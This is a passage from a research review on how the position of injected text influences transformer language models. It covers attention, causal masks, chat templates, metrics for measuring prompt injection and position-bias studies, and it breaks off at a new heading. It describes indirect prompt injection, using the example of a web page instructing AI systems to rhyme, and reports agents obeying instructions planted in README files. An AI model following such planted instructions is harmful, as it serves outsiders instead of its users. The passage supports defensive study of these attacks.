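# How the position of injected text changes its influence on transformer language models

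## Attention, prompts and injected text

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model. The attacker plants an instruction in text that the model will process, and the model follows it as if it came from the software's owner or user. The danger is greatest with agents, programs in which a model reads web pages, emails and files for a user and acts on what it finds by sending messages, running code or moving money.

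Most research on these attacks has concerned their wording, but their placement also changes the outcome. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where You Inject Matters*, kept the wording of an instruction fixed and moved it between the files of a coding project. An agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.4 obeyed the instruction 2.6 times as often when it was in the project's documentation (a README or TODO file) as when it was in a code or data file. Attention, the operation through which a model draws on earlier text, may explain the difference, because models do not draw on all of that text evenly.

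### How a transformer processes text

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. Text enters a transformer as tokens, each a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps that follow. The software converts each token to an integer and then to a list of numbers, a vector called an embedding. A stack of layers transforms these vectors, and the model converts the result at the last position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, appends it to the sequence and repeats the process, so each new token depends on the whole prompt and the answer so far.

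A layer has two parts. The first contains several attention heads working in parallel (eight in the 2017 model), each of which copies information from some token positions to others. The second, a feed-forward network, processes every position separately. Each part adds its output to a running vector at each position instead of overwriting what was there. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream. At any depth it equals the original embedding plus the output of all the layers below, and layers pass information to one another only through it.

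The feed-forward network processes each position separately, so a sentence on a web page can affect the tokens a model writes later only through attention. Attention therefore plays some part in every successful injection, but it remains unclear whether the amount of attention injected text receives explains how closely the model follows it.

### One attention head over four tokens

Vaswani and colleagues define the operation in one line:

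Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

For every token, a head multiplies the residual stream by three learned matrices to get three short vectors, a query, a key and a value. Q, K and V are these vectors stacked into tables, and d is the number of entries in a key. The head scores each token it may read by taking the dot product of the current token's query with that token's key and dividing by √d. Without the division, scores would grow with d, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores leave the softmax with gradients too small to learn from. The softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which gives attention weights between 0 and 1 that sum to 1. The head's output is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight.

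This example uses the four tokens "Summarise", "this", "rhyme" and ":", with invented numbers and d = 4. The head is computing attention at the colon, whose query is (1, 1, 1, 1).

| Token | Key | Query · key | Divided by √4 | e to that power | Attention weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.61 | (0.2, 0) | (0.12, 0) |
| this | (1, −1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.08 | (0, 1) | (0, 0.08) |
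| rhyme | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.22 | (3, 0) | (0.67, 0) |
| : | (0, 0, 1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.08 | (0, 1) | (0, 0.08) |

The weights sum to 1 before rounding, and the output is about (0.80, 0.17). "Summarise" receives 61% of the attention, nearly three times the share of "rhyme". But "rhyme" contributes 0.67 of the 0.80 in the output's first number, while "Summarise" contributes only 0.12 because its value vector is so small.

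Elhage and colleagues explain that different matrices determine where an attention head reads from and what information it takes from there. Another learned matrix then transforms the head's output before it joins the residual stream, and later layers may or may not use it. Elhage and colleagues also saw hints that some heads and neurons erase what earlier layers wrote. Attention weights therefore measure where heads read, but not how that reading affected the answer.

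### Word order and the causal mask

The formula does not depend on token order. If "Summarise" and "rhyme" swapped places but kept their keys and values, the output at the colon would be identical. Vaswani and colleagues therefore added a positional encoding to each embedding, a vector that depends only on the token's index in the sequence. They built it from sine and cosine waves of many different wavelengths, expecting that the model would then easily learn to attend by relative distance. An encoding learned in training gave nearly identical results. Later models use other schemes, also to make a head's scores depend on a token's position as well as its content.

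The causal mask lets each token attend only to itself and the tokens before it. A model trained to predict the next token must not have access to that token in advance, so the software sets the scores of all later tokens to minus infinity, which the softmax turns into weights of exactly zero. In the example, the colon can attend to all four tokens, "this" only to "Summarise" and itself, and "Summarise" only to itself, with a weight of 1.

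Because of the causal mask, a developer's instruction at the start of the prompt produces the same internal vectors regardless of what a web page later in the prompt contains. A sentence injected into that page therefore cannot weaken the model's representation of the instruction. It can only change what information later tokens take from the instruction and the page. The mask and the positional encoding also give some positions more influence than others, whatever words they contain.

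### How a conversation becomes one sequence

A chat product shows its user separate messages, but the model receives them all as "just a sequence of tokens", as Hugging Face's guide *Chat templates* puts it. A chat template, a fixed pattern that comes with each model, joins the messages and puts control tokens between them to mark who is speaking. These markers are a matter of convention, and the guide shows two chat models made from the same base model that use different ones.

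The template OpenAI (2025) published for its open-weight gpt-oss models has five roles: system, developer, user, assistant and tool. The developer role holds what most people call the system prompt. Each message consists of an opening marker, a header naming the role, a second marker, the content and a closing marker. When the model calls a tool such as a web browser, the software appends the result as another message with the tool's name in its header, and the model continues from there. If someone asks an assistant to summarise a page, the sequence contains the system and developer messages, the user's request, the model's call to the browser and then the text of the page, so the untrusted page is the message closest to the answer.

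When instructions conflict, OpenAI ranks them by authority, with system text highest and tool text lowest. Models have to learn this ranking in training because the architecture does not enforce it. Tokens from a web page pass through the same matrices and the same softmax as tokens from the developer. Role markers are also tokens, and they affect the output only as far as the model has learned to use them. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) argues that models often infer who is speaking from other cues, such as style and position.

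Databases had a similar weakness called SQL injection, in which an attacker types a command into a form field and the database runs it. Parameterised queries largely fixed this by telling the database engine which parts of a query are data, which the engine never executes. A language model has no place to attach such a label. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C says that inside a model "there is only ever 'next token'", and doubts that prompt injection will ever have an equally complete fix. Training can teach a model to discount instructions in tool output, and often does. This makes the model less likely to follow them but doesn't rule it out, so the position of injected text can still matter.

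### Direct and indirect injection

*Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2023) gave an early formal definition of prompt injection. An application has a target task, which consists of an instruction and some data, and a prompt injection makes the application perform an injected task instead. An attacker can inject text directly, by typing it to the model, or indirectly, by writing something that the model later reads for another user, who may never see it.

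For example, a user might ask an assistant to summarise a web page about bicycle repair, where the page's author has included a sentence asking AI systems to answer in rhyme. If the summary rhymes, the indirect injection has succeeded. In a direct injection, the user would try to get rhymes from an assistant whose developer had told it to write plain prose.

This case fits the 2023 definition awkwardly because a rhyming summary is still a summary, so the injected task has altered the target task without replacing it. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, use a looser test in which an attack succeeds if the response materially follows the injected instruction, and a change of format can count. Rhyme is useful for studying placement because it is easy to check and a model has no safety reason to refuse it. However, a model that follows an injected instruction to rhyme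 may well refuse one to send a stranger money.

Text written to steer a model need not be hostile. Nakibly and Babo (*Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, 2026) searched 142.7 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments for hidden text addressed to AI agents, and confirmed 2,281 cases. In two thirds of these, projects were coordinating their own agents. Only 43 were attacks on someone else's agent, about one for every 3.3 million items. The same words could be routine configuration if a project's owner wrote them and an attack if an outsider did, so wording alone does not show whether the text is hostile.

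### Measuring obedience and detection

The usual measure of obedience is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of trials in which the model follows the injected instruction. But an agent chooses what to open, so it may never read the injected text. Suppose an assistant runs 100 times, opens the bicycle page in 60 runs and rhymes in 30 of those. Its ASR is 30%. Guo and colleagues mostly report a conditional ASR, which counts only trials in which the model read the injected text. In this example it is 50%. The two rates can differ widely. In their coding tests, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro opened the README and TODO files in under 5% of runs, compared with 77–88% for code and data files. A plain ASR would have made the documentation look safe because the agent rarely opened it.

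Papers also use the term for other quantities. *AttackEval* (2026) counts an attack as successful if it gets past a filter and reaches the model, regardless of how the model responds. Even when papers use the same definition, a fair test needs trials without an injection, because an assistant summarising a page of nursery rhymes, for example, might rhyme without being told to.

Detectors give each input a score, so they need a different measure, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose three injected pages score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two clean pages score 0.5 and 0.2. The injected page scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one injected and one clean page, so the AUROC is 0.83.

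"Positive" may mean that an injection is present or that it worked, and Gupta and Tembey score the two separately. AUROC does not reflect how rare attacks are. At the GitHub rate, a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of clean items would raise about 33,000 false alarms for each real attack.

### What "position" can mean

Studies in this literature use "position" to mean three things: the token index, counted from the start of the whole prompt; the place within one document, such as the top or bottom of a page; and the kind of source, such as a README file or a calendar entry, or the user's or tool's slot in the chat template. They often vary more than one of these at a time. Guo and colleagues separate the last two by writing an injection as its content c plus a location (s, p), where s is the "surface", or kind of place an agent reads from, and p is the start, middle or end of that surface.

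Changing a request's place in the document or its source usually changes its token index too. If the instructions and the user's request take up 500 tokens and a page about bicycles takes up another 2,000, a request for rhyme begins at token 501 if it is at the top of the page and sits near token 2,500 if it is at the bottom. Moving the rhyme request down the page therefore changes its place in the document and its token index, and also brings it nearer to the answer. If the assistant then opens a second page of 3,000 tokens, the rhyme request keeps its index and its place at the bottom of the first page, but it is 3,000 tokens further from the answer. Moving it into the user's own message would change its source and usually its index.

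To measure how position affects a model's obedience to an injected instruction, experimenters can move the instruction without changing its words and count successes and failures. They must keep track of which kind of position has changed. Testing whether attention explains the effect requires examining the model's internals. In *Attention Tracker*, Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024) added up the attention weights from the last token of the prompt to the trusted instruction. In certain heads, the sum fell when an injected instruction was present, and they attribute the model's obedience to this shift.

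The four-token example gives one reason for doubt, since a token can receive most of the weight and contribute little. The injected wording might also draw attention and produce obedience through separate mechanisms, so that both increase without one causing the other. To test whether attention causes obedience, researchers have to change the attention directly while keeping the text the same, and see whether the model still obeys.

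## Why the architecture gives some positions more influence

Even before training, a transformer gives some input positions more influence than others. This position bias can take the form of primacy, which favours the start of the input, or recency, which favours the end. The causal mask and the residual stream produce both biases, and positional encodings shift the balance between primacy and recency. A two-layer model with three input tokens is enough to show how these biases arise.

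### Three tokens and two layers

Suppose each layer has one attention head, and each token divides its attention evenly among the tokens that the causal mask lets it attend to. Token 1 attends only to itself, token 2 gives 1/2 each to tokens 1 and 2, and token 3 gives 1/3 each to tokens 1, 2 and 3. Attention in an untrained model is almost this even, because its random queries and keys produce scores close to zero. This example leaves out the residual stream for now.

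After the first layer, position 3 holds one third of each token, so no token has an advantage yet. Position 2 holds half of token 1 and half of token 2, and position 1 holds only token 1. In the second layer, token 3 reads these three mixtures, again with equal weights, and its final vector draws on the original tokens in these shares:

| Original token | Via position 1 | Via position 2 | Via position 3 | Share |
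|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 × 1 | 1/3 × 1/2 | 1/3 × 1/3 | 11/18 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/3 × 1/2 | 1/3 × 1/3 | 5/18 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 × 1/3 | 2/18 |

Each entry above zero is one path through the network. Token 1 has three paths to the final vector, token 2 has two and token 3 has one. Token 1 has 61% of the influence, although no head gives it extra weight, because the later positions already contained part of it when token 3 attended to them.

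To bring the residual stream back in, let each layer's result be half the old vector and half the attention output. Token 2 now gives 1/4 to token 1 and 3/4 to itself. Token 3 gives 1/6 to token 1, 1/6 to token 2 and 2/3 to itself. The same sum over paths gives a different result:

| Original token | Via position 1 | Via position 2 | Via position 3 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/6 × 1 | 1/6 × 1/4 | 2/3 × 1/6 | 23/72 |
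| 2 | 0 | 1/6 × 3/4 | 2/3 × 1/6 | 17/72 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 × 2/3 | 32/72 |

The first, middle and last tokens now have shares of 32%, 24% and 44%, which form a U shape. The mask still favours early tokens, but the last token's information can also reach the output without moving to another position.

Multiplying weights along each path and adding up the paths is called attention rollout. Abnar and Zuidema introduced it in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020) to trace a model's output back to its input, using the same half-and-half mixture for the residual stream. They trained a six-layer model to predict whether a verb should be singular or plural, then blanked out input tokens one at a time to measure how much each mattered. Attention weights in the last layer correlated only weakly with this measure (0.29), while rollout correlated much more strongly (0.71).

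Abnar and Zuidema's model had no causal mask. They warned that with a causal mask, rollout would be biased towards the first tokens, and they advised correcting for this. Later theorists have treated the bias as a real property of the model. Rollout alone cannot show whether it is, because it describes how attention passes information along and, as *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) stresses, not exactly how the hidden states change. Checking this requires a measure of influence that does not use attention weights. The usual one is a gradient, which measures how much the output would change if the embedding at one position changed slightly.

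### From three tokens to a long prompt

Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, worked out the even-attention model for any length and depth. Without residuals, the share of token j in the last of L tokens after H layers is

C(L−1, j−1) × Σ (−1)^(m−j) C(L−j, m−j) (1/m)^H, summed over m from j to L,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. For token 2 in the example this is 2 × (1/4 − 1/9), or 5/18, as before.

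For long inputs the formula becomes much simpler. Let x be a token's position as a fraction of the input, so that x is near 0 at the start and 1 at the end. Influence per unit of length is then

(ln 1/x)^(H−1) / (H−1)!

If each token averages equally over all positions up to its own, the influence of a token on the last position in an L-layer model is ln(1/x)^(L−1)/(L−1)!, where x is the token's position as a fraction of the input length. With one layer this equals 1 everywhere, so there is no bias. With two layers, the last token averages over all positions y, each of which has already averaged over everything before it with weight 1/y. A token at x is included in every average from x to 1, and integrating 1/y over that range gives ln(1/x). Each further layer repeats the integration, which raises the power by one and produces the factorial. According to this formula, the first tenth of the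 input has 10% of the influence with one layer, 33% with two, 60% with three and 97% with six.

Residual connections add a second term. If α is the share of each layer's output that comes from attention, a token's information can skip all H attention layers with weight (1−α)^H. This path adds influence only for the last token, because the model produces its answer at that position. Other paths skip some layers and use attention in the rest, so they behave like paths in a shallower network. The full influence profile is a spike at the last token plus a weighted sum of the curves for 1 to H layers.

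The spike at the last token can be far higher than the preceding token's influence and still be a tiny share of the total. With α at one half and 24 layers, the last token has about one part in 17 million of the total influence. In a 2,048-token input, that share is still about 85 times that of the token just before it.

Chowdhury compared the formulas with gradients in Qwen2-0.5B, a 24-layer model, with random weights and 2,048 input tokens. The measured and calculated profiles had a rank correlation of 0.99. Two versions of GPT-2, which uses a different positional encoding and normalisation, also showed the U shape before training. So a model does not need to learn the bias towards the start, and the bias is not merely a fault of rollout.

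Training changed the profile but kept its U shape. In the pretrained Qwen2-0.5B, averaged over 200 sequences, the peak-to-trough ratio grew from about 100 to about 1,000, and the spike at the last token spread over the final 10–15% of the input. When Chowdhury joined 300-token excerpts from different documents without separators, new peaks also appeared at the joins. An injected sentence at the top of a retrieved page may therefore have more influence than its token index alone suggests.

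In a chat prompt, the last token usually belongs to the marker that opens the assistant's turn, which an attacker does not write. A spike in influence on that token alone would give injected text no advantage. Text near the end of a web page or tool result gains from recency only if the benefit extends to earlier tokens. Training and positional encodings can both extend it.

### How positional encodings compete with the mask

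In *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) treat the attention mask as a directed graph. Each token is a node, and an arrow runs from token j to token i if i can attend to j. A path with one step per layer is a route that information can take through the model. The causal mask only allows steps that stay at the same token or move to a later one.

They first add ALiBi, an encoding that lowers a token's score in proportion to its distance. If the penalty is m per token, attention to a token d places back shrinks roughly as e^(−md). Because paths never go backwards, the steps from one token to another always add up to the same distance, whatever route they take. Every path therefore pays about the same total penalty, and what remains is to count the paths. For a model with t+1 layers, Wu and colleagues find that influence at distance d is, up to constant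 factors,

C(t+d, d) × e^(−md)

The first factor grows with distance, which favours the start, while the second shrinks with distance and favours the end. In the three-token example, t is 1 and token 1 is two places back, so the first factor gives the three paths in the table.

The product is largest at a distance of about t/(e^m − 1). With 32 layers and a penalty of 0.1 per token, the peak is about 295 tokens back. Raising the penalty to 0.5 moves it to about 48 tokens back, while doubling the number of layers at a penalty of 0.1 moves it to about 600. If the prompt is shorter than this distance, the first token has the most influence. In a much longer prompt, the formula gives a hump some way before the end instead of a U shape. The analysis leaves out residual connections, which add the missing peak at the last token.

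Rotary position embedding (RoPE) is now more common, and its effect is harder to describe. It splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, some faster than others. When a head compares a query with a key, the rotations affect the score only through the difference between their angles, so the score depends on the two tokens' content and the distance between them.

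Wu and colleagues analysed the simplest case, in which an attention head uses only the slowest-rotating pair of dimensions and the angles stay small. Attention then falls off as e^(−cd²θ²), where c is a constant, d is the distance in tokens, and θ is the rotation per token, typically about 1/10,000. At a distance of 1,000 tokens the exponent is −0.01c, so attention declines far more slowly than with ALiBi. Adding layers still shifts influence towards the start of the input.

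The decline is not guaranteed outside this case. *Position Encoding in Transformers* (2026) points out that each pair contributes sines and cosines of distance, which rise and fall, so a head's score for a given query and key can increase as they move apart. *Chimera* (2026) describes the decline as an average over many pairs, which trained heads can bypass. It found that heads in the language model Qwen3-4B use the fast pairs to pick out nearby positions, while the slow pairs mostly match content over long distances. A head that relies on the slow pairs could find an instruction thousands of tokens back with little penalty for distance.

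In an untrained model, RoPE has no effect on the average profile. Random queries and keys point in every direction equally often, so rotating them doesn't change their distribution. Chowdhury measured almost the same U-shaped profile with and without RoPE. RoPE's influence on position bias must therefore come from how heads learn to use it. Han, Hu and Zhang (2026) report a compatible result in *LLM Biases* for transformers that recommend products, where relative encodings can tilt the output towards older or newer items in a user's history, depending on the strength of the positional signal.

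Experiments that change only the position encoding provide more direct evidence. *RoPE is Dead, Long Live RoPE* (2026) compared six encodings while keeping the architecture, training data and training budget fixed. The paper's own method, DaRoPE, adapts to the data and was less biased toward recent text. Two models with the same mask and training text can therefore differ in how strongly they favour recent text.

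RoPE also does not fully hide a token's absolute position. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri found in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026) that attention in trained RoPE models depends on the token index as well as on distance. One cause is the causal mask, which makes the softmax sum over more tokens later in the sequence. The other is the residual stream, which carries a signal from the first token into later layers. Removing the mask reduced the dependence among the first five positions by 80% in a Qwen model, 62% in a Llama model and 49% in a Mistral model. The whole effect was small beyond the first 25 tokens. System and developer messages usually fill those first 25 positions, so this mechanism should matter little for a sentence on a web page.

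### Why deep models do not collapse onto the first token

Wu and colleagues prove that without residual connections, the path-counting theory leads to an implausible result, with the first token's share of influence approaching 100% as layers are added, whatever the text says. The softmax gives a weight above zero to every token a position can attend to, so in every layer each position takes in at least a little of token 1. Token 1 can attend only to itself, so it takes in nothing from the others while its share at later positions grows with depth.

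Influence also collapses onto early tokens under other masks. If each token can read only a fixed window of recent tokens, the collapse is slower but still ends at the first token. If all tokens can read a block at the start of the prompt, influence collapses onto that block, and each token in it keeps some share. Wu and colleagues connect this collapse to attention sinks, the early tokens that receive large attention weights in trained models.

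Real language models have dozens of layers and have not collapsed in this way, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. Residuals are the obvious explanation, but adding them in a fixed proportion is not enough. Extending the three-token example shows why:

| Layers | Attention's share of each layer | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 61.1% | 27.8% | 11.1% |
| 10 | 100% | 99.8% | 0.2% | under 0.1% |
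| 2 | 50% | 31.9% | 23.6% | 44.4% |
| 10 | 50% | 90.5% | 7.8% | 1.7% |
| 10 | 10% | 30.4% | 19.4% | 50.2% |

With a mixing share of one half per layer, the U shape is gone by the tenth layer. Ten layers at a share of one tenth give nearly the same U as two layers at one half, because the shape depends on the total amount of mixing, which is 1 in both cases (10 × 0.1 and 2 × 0.5).

Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, turn this into a theorem. They write each layer as

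R = (1 − λ)I + λA

where A holds the attention weights, I leaves every token where it is, and λ is attention's share, which can differ from layer to layer. Suppose the number of layers grows without limit, with weights that stay within bounds. If the λ values add up to a finite total, later tokens keep some influence. If the total is infinite, everything collapses onto the first token. Any constant λ above zero gives an infinite total, so the half-and-half rule of Abnar and Zuidema delays the collapse without preventing it.

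Real models have finitely many layers, and Herasimchyk and colleagues do not show that trained models would meet the first condition if someone kept adding layers. They prove three weaker results for models of ordinary depth. Each additional layer moves influence towards the start or leaves it unchanged. A smaller λ moves influence towards the end, as does an encoding such as ALiBi that always favours recent tokens. These results assume that later tokens generally attend to later positions than earlier tokens do. In the models they tested, attention patterns averaged over many texts came very close to meeting this assumption.

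### A test on ten trained models

To apply the theory, Herasimchyk and colleagues calculated λ for every layer from the sizes of the residual stream before the layer, the attention output, and the two combined. If attention adds little to a large residual stream, λ is small. They needed only an ordinary run of the model for this calculation, so they did not fit λ to the influence profile that the theory is supposed to predict.

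They tested ten models with 3 to 176 billion parameters and 28 to 80 layers, five using ALiBi and five using RoPE, on three collections of text. In each of the 30 settings, they used inputs of 256 tokens and compared the predicted profile with one measured from gradients. Their error measure, the normalised Wasserstein distance, is the average distance that influence would have to move to turn one profile into the other, as a fraction of the input length. The average error was 0.09 with the measured λ values, compared with 0.62 for attention without residuals and 0.60 for the half-and-half rule.

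That figure somewhat overstates the theory's success. The two older methods put nearly all influence on the first token, and a completely flat profile can never be more than 0.5 away from any other profile. Predicting no position bias at all would therefore have beaten both averages. The large gap shows that the older rollouts were badly wrong for deep models, but it is weaker evidence that the new one has the details right.

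Several further checks are more informative:

- Blanking out tokens instead of using gradients gave an average error of 0.10. The two ways of measuring influence differed from each other by 0.06, so much of the remaining error could come from the measurement.
- With 2,048 tokens of input, the measured λ values still gave the best prediction for every model, with errors between 0.04 and 0.16. For some of the shallower ALiBi models the advantage nearly disappeared: in one with 30 layers, the error was 0.14 against 0.15 for the half-and-half rule.
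- In six models, Herasimchyk and colleagues multiplied every attention output by 0.8 or 1.2 and predicted how influence at the start and end would change. They got the direction right in all 24 comparisons, although four of the measured changes were too small to distinguish from zero. Most changes were smaller than predicted.

The scaling experiment is the best evidence that the balance between attention and the residual stream helps cause position bias, because it changed that balance without changing the text. The intervention was mild, and the models kept their original top prediction for 83–94% of prompts.

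Chowdhury objects that λ values taken from trained models already reflect training, so they cannot show that the architecture alone produces the bias. Herasimchyk and colleagues reply, in effect, that Chowdhury's constant mixing collapses in deep networks and gives a spike at the last token instead of the broad rise seen in trained models. Both points are fair. Chowdhury's study explains where the bias starts, while the study by Herasimchyk and colleagues describes its shape after training much better.

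### What the theories leave out

All three theories largely leave out how particular words affect attention. Chowdhury makes attention uniform. For the ALiBi models, Herasimchyk and colleagues set the content part of every score to zero and keep only the mask and the distance penalty. They could not do this for RoPE, which works by rotating the content vectors, so they averaged attention over many texts instead. Wu and colleagues let attention depend on content, but their limits and rates hold for any text and give little information about a particular sentence. None of the three theories treats feed-forward networks or normalisation as a source of bias.

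A trained head can override the general pattern. Herasimchyk and colleagues give a three-token example in which token 3 directs 98% of its attention to token 2, and token 2 directs 99% to itself. With a total mixing of 2, tokens 1, 2 and 3 have about 2%, 84% and 14% of the influence. The middle token dominates even though the mask and the residual stream are both present. An injected instruction in the middle of a long page could gain influence in the same way if its wording attracts strong attention.

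Huan and Yuan (2026), in *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers*, reach the same conclusion in a more general setting. The mask can amplify the influence of early positions, and the residual stream can preserve a bias towards the end, but neither guarantees a U-shaped pattern by itself. They prove that both ends have more influence than the middle only under extra conditions on how strong these effects are and how they interact.

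Measurements in trained models support the general tendency but also show its limits. In *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026) found that the importance of each position stayed much the same across different texts, even after they scrambled the words. But function words such as "the" showed more recency and content words showed more primacy, which a theory that ignores content cannot explain.

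Training data can also create a U shape. Wu and colleagues trained small attention-only networks to find the item in a list that matched a query and return its label. When the answer was equally likely to be anywhere in the training lists, deeper networks favoured early answers more strongly, as the theory predicts, and both encodings weakened this preference. Accuracy was lowest in the middle only when the training answers were always at the start or the end. The "lost in the middle" dip measured in language models could therefore partly reflect where people tend to put important information.

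A gradient measures how much the output would change if a token's embedding changed, but not whether the model would follow an instruction containing that token. The output may be very sensitive to an injected request for rhyme even when the model declines the request in its answer. Chowdhury does not claim that gradients measure how well a model retrieves information, and Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the link to performance for later work. The architecture gives text near the start or end of a prompt an initial advantage on average, but a model's response to a particular injected sentence also depends on the sentence's wording and on what the attention heads have learned.

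## Position effects on ordinary text in trained models

Researchers have mostly tested whether trained models use text better in some positions than in others by moving a fact around a long, harmless prompt and asking the model for it. Models from 2023 often missed facts in the middle of the prompt. The best current models rarely miss them on this kind of test, but position still has large effects on harder tests.

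### Lost in the middle

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the Middle*, took 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google and that a Wikipedia paragraph answers. For each question they built prompts of 10, 20 or 30 short passages, only one of which held the answer. The rest were near misses, which a search system had ranked as relevant. The question came last. Liu and colleagues then moved the answer passage and measured accuracy, with these results for 20 passages:

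| Place of the answer | 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 75.8% | 57.2% | 53.8% | 55.4% | 63.2% |
| LongChat-13B | 68.6% | 57.4% | 55.3% | 52.5% | 55.0% |
| Claude-1.3 | 59.9% | 55.9% | 56.8% | 57.2% | 60.1% |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 53.7% | 51.8% | 52.2% | 52.7% | 56.3% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy fell 22 points when the passage containing the answer moved from first place to tenth. It did slightly worse with the answer in the middle than with no passages at all, when it scored 56.1%. The U shape seems less universal in light of the other models, since LongChat mainly favoured the start and the remaining two varied by less than five points.

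The U shape remained when Liu and colleagues put the passages in random order and mentioned this in the prompt, which suggests that it does not come from models expecting search results in order of relevance. Instruction training did not create the bias either, since the base version of MPT-30B had a gap of nearly 10 points between its best and worst positions, compared with about 4 after instruction training. In the Llama 2 family, the 7-billion-parameter model favoured only the end, while the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models favoured both ends. Larger models usually have more layers, which in theory shifts influence towards the start, but they also differ in other ways.

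### How much of the effect remains

Later papers found that the shape of this curve can change. *HELMET* (2024), a benchmark with inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, found that models mostly did best when the relevant text was near the end, and that in long inputs they often did better with text in the middle than at the start. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) trained Mistral-7B on questions that depended on short segments of long inputs, to teach it that any position could matter. This largely removed the drop in performance in the middle, which supports the idea that training data helps determine the curve.

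*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the 20-passage design with current models and 500 questions per language. In English, the gap between the best and worst positions was 2.1 points for GPT-5.2, 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4 and 6.8 for the small Qwen3-1.7B. Most models still did slightly better when the relevant passage was near the start or end of the input, but GPT-5.2's gap is only about ten questions out of 500, so chance may explain part of it. Position mattered less for DeepSeek's models when they reasoned at length before answering. The gaps were often larger in other languages, reaching 6.2 points for DeepSeek-V4 in Arabic.

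This test was easier than the original because Li and colleagues filled the prompts with random passages instead of related ones that didn't contain the answer. That cannot explain the whole improvement, since the 2023 models had trouble using information in the middle of the prompt even when the other passages were random.

How accuracy varies with position also depends on the task. In *MGAL* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, accuracy was lowest in the middle for tasks about words and paragraphs, but most models did best there when they had to fill in a missing sentence. *MGAL* attributes this to shallow cues such as overlapping words, not to better understanding of the middle. In practical retrieval systems, misleading passages can also occupy the favoured positions. Rahimi and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Cuconasu and colleagues in which this made the overall effect of position marginal.

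### Attention to the item a model needs

Accuracy alone does not show whether a model failed to attend to a fact or attended to it but failed to use it. Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigate Position Bias in LLMs via Scaling a Single Hidden States Channel*, separated these steps with a simpler task. They gave Mistral-7B a list of 50 key-value pairs of random strings, asked for the value for one key, and measured the attention weights from the last token of the prompt to each pair.

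Early layers attended mostly to the start and end of the list, wherever the needed pair was. Layers 15 to 20 picked out the needed pair, but gave it more weight when it was near either end than when it was in the middle. Accuracy varied with position in the same way. Doubling the attention weights on a pair in the middle raised accuracy there, so the lower weights probably contributed to the lower accuracy.

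Yu and colleagues also traced part of the bias to the causal mask. In a few early layers, they blocked attention from the needed pair to the pairs before it. Attention to the needed pair then rose in layers 15 to 20, which they had not altered, and accuracy for pairs in the middle came close to accuracy for pairs at the start. The early layers must therefore have passed on positional information through the residual stream. Yu and colleagues found single entries in the residual vectors that rose or fell steadily along the prompt, and rescaling one of them often reduced the bias. On a longer list of 140 pairs, this raised Gemma-7B's average accuracy from 82.3% to 97.5% but lowered Llama-2-13B's from 71.0% to 53.9%. They note that newer models such as Qwen2.5 already do such tasks almost perfectly.

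A similar curve appears across whole documents. Yi, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Basin*, averaged the attention weights from the tokens of a question to each document in a list. In all ten models they tested, the first and last documents received more attention than those in the middle. The pattern disappeared when they ran the documents together by removing punctuation, capital letters and labels such as "Document [1]". Token index alone cannot explain the pattern, because the text still had a start and an end without this formatting. Trained models seem to give more attention to the edges of a list when it is recognisable as one. The influence of injected text could therefore depend on where its web page appears among other pages, as well as where the text appears within the page.

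Yi and colleagues used the pattern to choose a better order. They measured each model's attention to every slot in its first layer, then put the most relevant document in the slot with the most attention, the next most relevant in the slot with the second most, and so on. They tested this on two sets of questions that require facts from several documents, with five documents per question. The average accuracies over the ten models were:

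| Order of the documents | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 42.6% | 32.8% |
| Most relevant first | 42.6% | 32.9% |
| Most relevant last | 43.6% | 34.5% |
| Most relevant at both ends | 42.9% | 32.1% |
| By measured attention | 44.7% | 34.7% |

Ordering documents by attention gained about two points over a random order. Putting the most relevant document last achieved about half of that gain on HotpotQA and nearly all of it on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Ordering by attention was best for seven of the ten models on HotpotQA and five on 2WikiMultiHopQA, with one tie. Attention measured in advance is therefore a useful guide to good positions, but only slightly better than putting the most relevant document last. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of attention from that of position, because moving a document changes both.

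### What earlier text cannot take in

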